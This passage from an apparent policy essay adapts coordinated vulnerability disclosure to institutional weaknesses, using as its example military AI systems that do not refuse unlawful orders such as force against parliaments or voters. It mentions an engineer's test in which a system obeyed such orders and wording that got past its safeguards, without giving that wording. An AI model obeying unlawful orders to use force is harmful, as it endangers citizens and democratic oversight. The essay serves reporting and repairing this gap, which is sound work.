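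In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a system for outsiders who find flaws in AI products. Piao and colleagues mention similar calls for standard reports, legal protection, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) later built an online form with only six required fields. It creates one report and can send it to many developers, coordinators and databases.

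| Design | What it covers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's guide | Vulnerabilities, including those that affect many vendors | Decades of real cases |
| Proposal by O’Brien and colleagues | Dangerous abilities of AI models | 66 interviews and two invented scenarios |
| The 2025 proposals | Flaws that outsiders find in AI systems | Arguments, which FLARE-AI partly puts into practice |
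| FLARE-AI, by Longpre and colleagues | Flaws in AI systems and harm they have caused | A survey of 12 reporting systems, advice from 49 experts, and trial sessions in which researchers reported real flaws; no measurements yet of whether it speeds up repairs |

All four deal with technology. Someone could use FLARE-AI to report a military model that obeyed an unlawful order, but the form has no place to report that no law prohibits building such a model.

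### The steps

#### 1. Check whether the weakness is already public

Someone who finds a software flaw can search public databases for an earlier record of it. No comparable database covers constitutions or chains of command, so someone who finds an institutional weakness has to search law journals, court rulings, bills and newspapers, and then check whether a widely available AI model can find the weakness without being pointed to it.

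A short search shows that the unlawful-orders gap is already public. The law scholars Grimal and Pollard have published an article on whether robots should refuse orders, and by June 2026 three Democratic senators had introduced bills on military AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. An embargo would therefore protect nothing, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats an embargo as over once a flaw is public. The finder can speak openly from the start and use the later steps to press for a repair.

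A detail can still be secret even when the general idea is public. For example, if an engineer learns that a particular system obeyed unlawful orders in testing, that finding is new and may be worth reporting privately.

#### 2. List the fixers and ask who would exploit it

When a flaw affects many products, CERT/CC lists the vendors and notifies them. Someone who finds an institutional weakness could similarly list the bodies able to fix it, but the list also needs to show whose consent each body must have to act and whether its leaders would gain by leaving the weakness in place.

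| Fixer | Repair it could make | Main obstacle | Could its leaders exploit the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Train models to refuse, and write this into model specs and contracts | The government can buy from someone else | Yes, if they build in a hidden loyalty |
| Defense Department | Demand refusal in contracts and test for it | It answers to the president | Yes |
| President | Order the department to do so | May prefer machines that obey | Yes |
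| Congress | Make refusal a condition of funding | Needs both chambers, and the president's signature or a two-thirds majority | Not directly, since members command no troops |
| Countries in the UN's conventional weapons talks | Agree on an international rule | All of them have to consent | Some governments might |

None of these is reliable alone. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that the limits on military AI increasingly depend on company policies, which companies can revise. OpenAI, for example, clarified its policy on weapons after a public backlash. Forethought adds that government contracts often forbid developers to keep any data, which makes it hard for them to notice misuse.

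Developers can also face consequences for limiting how their technology is used. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. The government moved to end some of the company's contracts, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The international route is slow. In November 2026, 128 countries agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, without promising a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on other outlets.

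CERT/CC advises everyone involved in a disclosure to presume benevolence, but its *CVD in a Nutshell* applies this presumption to people who report flaws. Someone who finds an institutional weakness should not presume the benevolence of whoever is responsible for fixing it if they could use it to take power.

#### 3. Choose at least two recipients who are rivals

Rivals who hold the same report can stop one another from suppressing it, but each of them might also leak it. In an example from CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, a hundred parties who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret keep it about 90% of the time. Two politicians who each have a 5% chance of leaking would be about as risky, so the finder should tell very few people and make sure that each can do something useful with the report.

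The engineer could write to the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed is in line to become its chair in January 2027 and Roger Wicker its senior Republican. The House committee is a less convenient choice for now. Defense Daily's *Kaine* notes that the House committee's top Republican, Mike Rogers, will not seek to keep the post and that two colleagues want it.

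The committee could still alert the White House by questioning the contractor that built the system. Banner and Backbone describes a new executive order that tells federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, so the president's staff might hear about the senators' questions within days. The engineer should therefore send enough evidence for the committee to judge the report before it contacts the contractor.

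CERT/CC suggests that a finder who fears retaliation report anonymously or ask a coordinator to pass the report on without naming them. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports. One of the Senate bills, Adam Schiff's HALO Act, would create confidential and anonymous channels for people who report misuse of military AI, but it has not yet passed.

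#### 4. Attach a draft repair and a stopgap

CERT/CC tells finders that they can report a flaw and do nothing further, because the vendor's engineers will write the patch. Legislators rarely have anyone ready to draft a fix, so a report is more likely to be acted on if it includes wording they can use. The wording also lets them see how large the change is.

To address the unlawful-orders gap, a finder could draft a contract clause from Forethought's proposed rule that AI systems follow the law. The clause would require a system to refuse clearly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to an officer outside the commander's chain of command.

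A clause requiring weapons to refuse unlawful attacks would be easier to defend if it applied only to domestic use, and it would still cover the main danger. Some people think a broader clause would do more harm than the weakness it fixes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out that an enemy could disguise its artillery as civilian buildings, so that the weapon refused a lawful attack. This is a serious problem on a battlefield, but it matters much less for orders to use force against a country's own parliament, courts or voters, which are the orders a coup needs.

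The stopgap should be a measure that one fixer can take alone. For example, the Defense Department could keep AI systems that cannot refuse orders out of domestic operations, or require two officers to approve their use there.

Existing proposals do not quite close the gap. The HALO Act would have a designated human commander retain ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision with a similar aim. Both keep a person in charge, which helps if an AI acts on its own, but they leave a commander who is plotting to seize power with the authority he wants over the weapons.

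#### 5. Set the deadline by the calendar

The finder of almost any software flaw can set a 90-day deadline for disclosure, although practice varies when many vendors are involved. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, recommends an embargo but does not specify its length. A procedure for institutional weaknesses could usefully borrow a deadline that the finder sets in advance and that the institution responsible for the fix cannot extend by stalling.

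For a weakness in an institution, the finder should set the end of the embargo by working backwards from the next occasion on which someone could exploit the weakness, such as an election, the first session of a parliament or the delivery of a weapon. If that occasion is twelve months away and a public repair would take about seven months, the embargo should end within five months, whatever the recipients promise.

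The annual defence bill sets the timetable for the unlawful-orders gap. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in the Senate that month, but the full Senate had not begun debate. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the bill's future uncertain.

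That is late to introduce new wording. Senator Mark Kelly had his provision in the bill by mid-June, so a finder who wants to influence the following year's bill should get a draft to the committees by about April 2027. If the committees then release a bill without the repair, the finder should publish the weakness while members can still propose the repair as an amendment. If the department is about to deploy the system before then, the deadline should be earlier.

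The time limit should be shorter when the recipient doesn't reply. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after two weeks without a reply if an agreed embargo has expired, or six weeks if nobody set a date. A senator's office can answer a letter in six weeks, even though Congress needs months to pass a law. A finder who hears nothing by then can try another recipient or publish.

#### 6. Decide how much each audience needs to know

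CERT/CC first notifies those who have to write the patch, and later those who only have to install it. An institution's defenders include soldiers, judges and voters, who have no patch to install but may have to recognise an improper order.

The committee needs the engineer's full test results, and so does the developer, unless the developer's leaders are under suspicion. The public needs to know that some military AI systems do not refuse unlawful orders, who could change that, and what the change would be. It does not need the name of the system or the wording that got past its safeguards. Anyone who holds classified information should get legal advice before sharing it, because disclosing it to the wrong person can be a crime.

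#### 7. Publish

CERT/CC recommends sending an unresponsive vendor a copy of the planned publication a few days in advance, to give it a last chance to prepare. The same advance notice suits most institutions, but not when the people responsible for fixing the weakness might exploit it or try to stop its publication.

The published version should include the draft repair and a dated log of who received the report and how they responded, like the log at the end of the sudo advisory. Voters can then see who had the chance to act. A finder who announced the deadline at the start can also answer accusations of timing the report to hurt one party.

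#### 8. Check the repair, and keep checking

Mirch tested the sudo patch the day after he received it. An institution's repair takes longer to check because it can fail at several points. Congress might pass a weaker clause, the department might leave the clause out of a contract, or the system might not do what the contract requires.

For the unlawful-orders gap, someone would have to give each new system unlawful orders in a simulation and report the results to Congress. One successful test is not enough, because an update can change how a model behaves and a later government can drop the requirement. Wilbanks and Chappell warned in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (July 2026) that important gaps remained in the Senate's proposals.

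### Who could act as coordinator?

Few people who find a weakness know how to reach two rival senators, and fewer can spend years tracking its repair. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator with technical expertise, good relationships, impartiality and strong security. They estimated that a 15-person office could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. They preferred a government office, but thought a private one might hire more easily and would not need a new law.

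To be impartial about institutional weaknesses, a coordinator has to be independent of the leader whose powers are in question. The coordinator also needs to be able to reach people who can fix the weakness, and finders need legal protection when they contact the coordinator.

| Candidate | Independence | Legal protection for finders | Access to fixers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | The Defense Department sponsors the institute that houses it | Can pass on reports without a name | Excellent with vendors, little with legislators |
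| New federal office, as O’Brien and colleagues propose | Answers to the president if it belongs to a department | Congress could write it into the law | Good within government |
| Defense Department's own AI reporting programme, which the House bill would create | Answers to the defence secretary | Depends on the final law | Good with the department's engineers and buyers |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | AI companies are its members | None of its own | Good with its members |
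| GAO | Works for Congress | Safest if a member of Congress passes on the report | Good with committees, including on secret matters |
| University centre or cross-party group of lawyers | Good, if no single donor or party controls it | None of its own | Depends on who belongs to it |

No candidate passes all three tests, but a cross-party group of lawyers is probably the best choice for weaknesses in public law. It can check the finding, draft a fix and approach both parties, as the American Law Institute's group did for the Electoral Count Act. Such a group would also suit the unlawful-orders gap if it included people who understand military contracts.

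A private group may have no right to see the engineer's test results, so the engineer could take them to GAO instead. GAO does not work for the president, and it has experience describing weapon flaws in general terms in public and in detail in secret briefings. A serving officer would do better to write to a member of Congress, which the military whistleblower law protects, and let the member ask GAO to investigate.

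An institution could also invite reports through the coordinator instead of setting up its own channel. CPO Magazine says a recent guide by several governments' cyber agencies lets software suppliers do this. A parliament that named a coordinator on its website would at least give finders somewhere to send reports.

### Do citizens have a right to know at once?

Citizens have a stronger claim to know about flaws in their constitution than customers have to know about flaws in Windows, because citizens cannot switch to another constitution and, in a democracy, the power to change it ultimately comes from them. When someone reports a weakness privately, a few insiders decide what everyone else may know about how they are governed.

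HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* repeats CERT/CC's reasoning that software users deserve to be told about a flaw, but that publishing it before anyone has reviewed and mitigated it only exposes them to attack. This reasoning applies to a constitution only if secrecy protects citizens, which requires that attackers have not noticed the weakness, the people told about it are trustworthy, and a repair is likely during the embargo. Few weaknesses in the limits on a leader's power meet all three conditions. Attackers have already noticed the unlawful-orders gap, so whoever finds it owes the public an explanation now.

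If an embargo is justified, it should end before the next election where voters could act on the information, unless publishing then would expose them to an immediate attack. The coordinator could also announce how many reports it holds and when each embargo ends, much as Project Zero announces early that a flaw exists. The announcement should not mention what each report is about, because even a vague hint can help someone use AI to find the weakness.

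This doesn't fully answer the objection, because for some months a few people would still know something important about the constitution that their fellow citizens did not. That is a real drawback, and a finder should not keep a weakness secret unless they can name the repair that secrecy would allow time for.

### Would a central list become a target?

A coordinator's files could become a guide to seizing power if someone stole them or a new government demanded them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place attracts attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store the reports. Finders can create a report on their own computer, download it and decide who gets it. O'Brien and colleagues would have their coordinator collect only what it needs to sort reports and pass them on.

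A coordinator for institutional weaknesses could follow both examples. After checking a report and forwarding it, the coordinator could delete the text and keep only the dates, the recipients and a digital fingerprint of the document, like the one in MakerDAO's "dark fix". If a recipient later denied receiving the report, the finder could produce the original and show that it matched the fingerprint.

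A coordinator that deletes the text of a report might not recognise a later report of the same flaw as a duplicate. This matters because CERT/CC advises vendors to reconsider the embargo when a second person reports a flaw, since others are evidently finding it too. To recognise duplicates, the coordinator could keep a one-line description of each open report on paper in a safe and destroy it on publication. A thief who got into the safe would still learn where to look, so the number of open reports matters more than how secure the safe is. If the coordinator publishes obvious weaknesses promptly and refuses to renew embargoes without evidence of progress, the safe should never hold more than a handful of descriptions.
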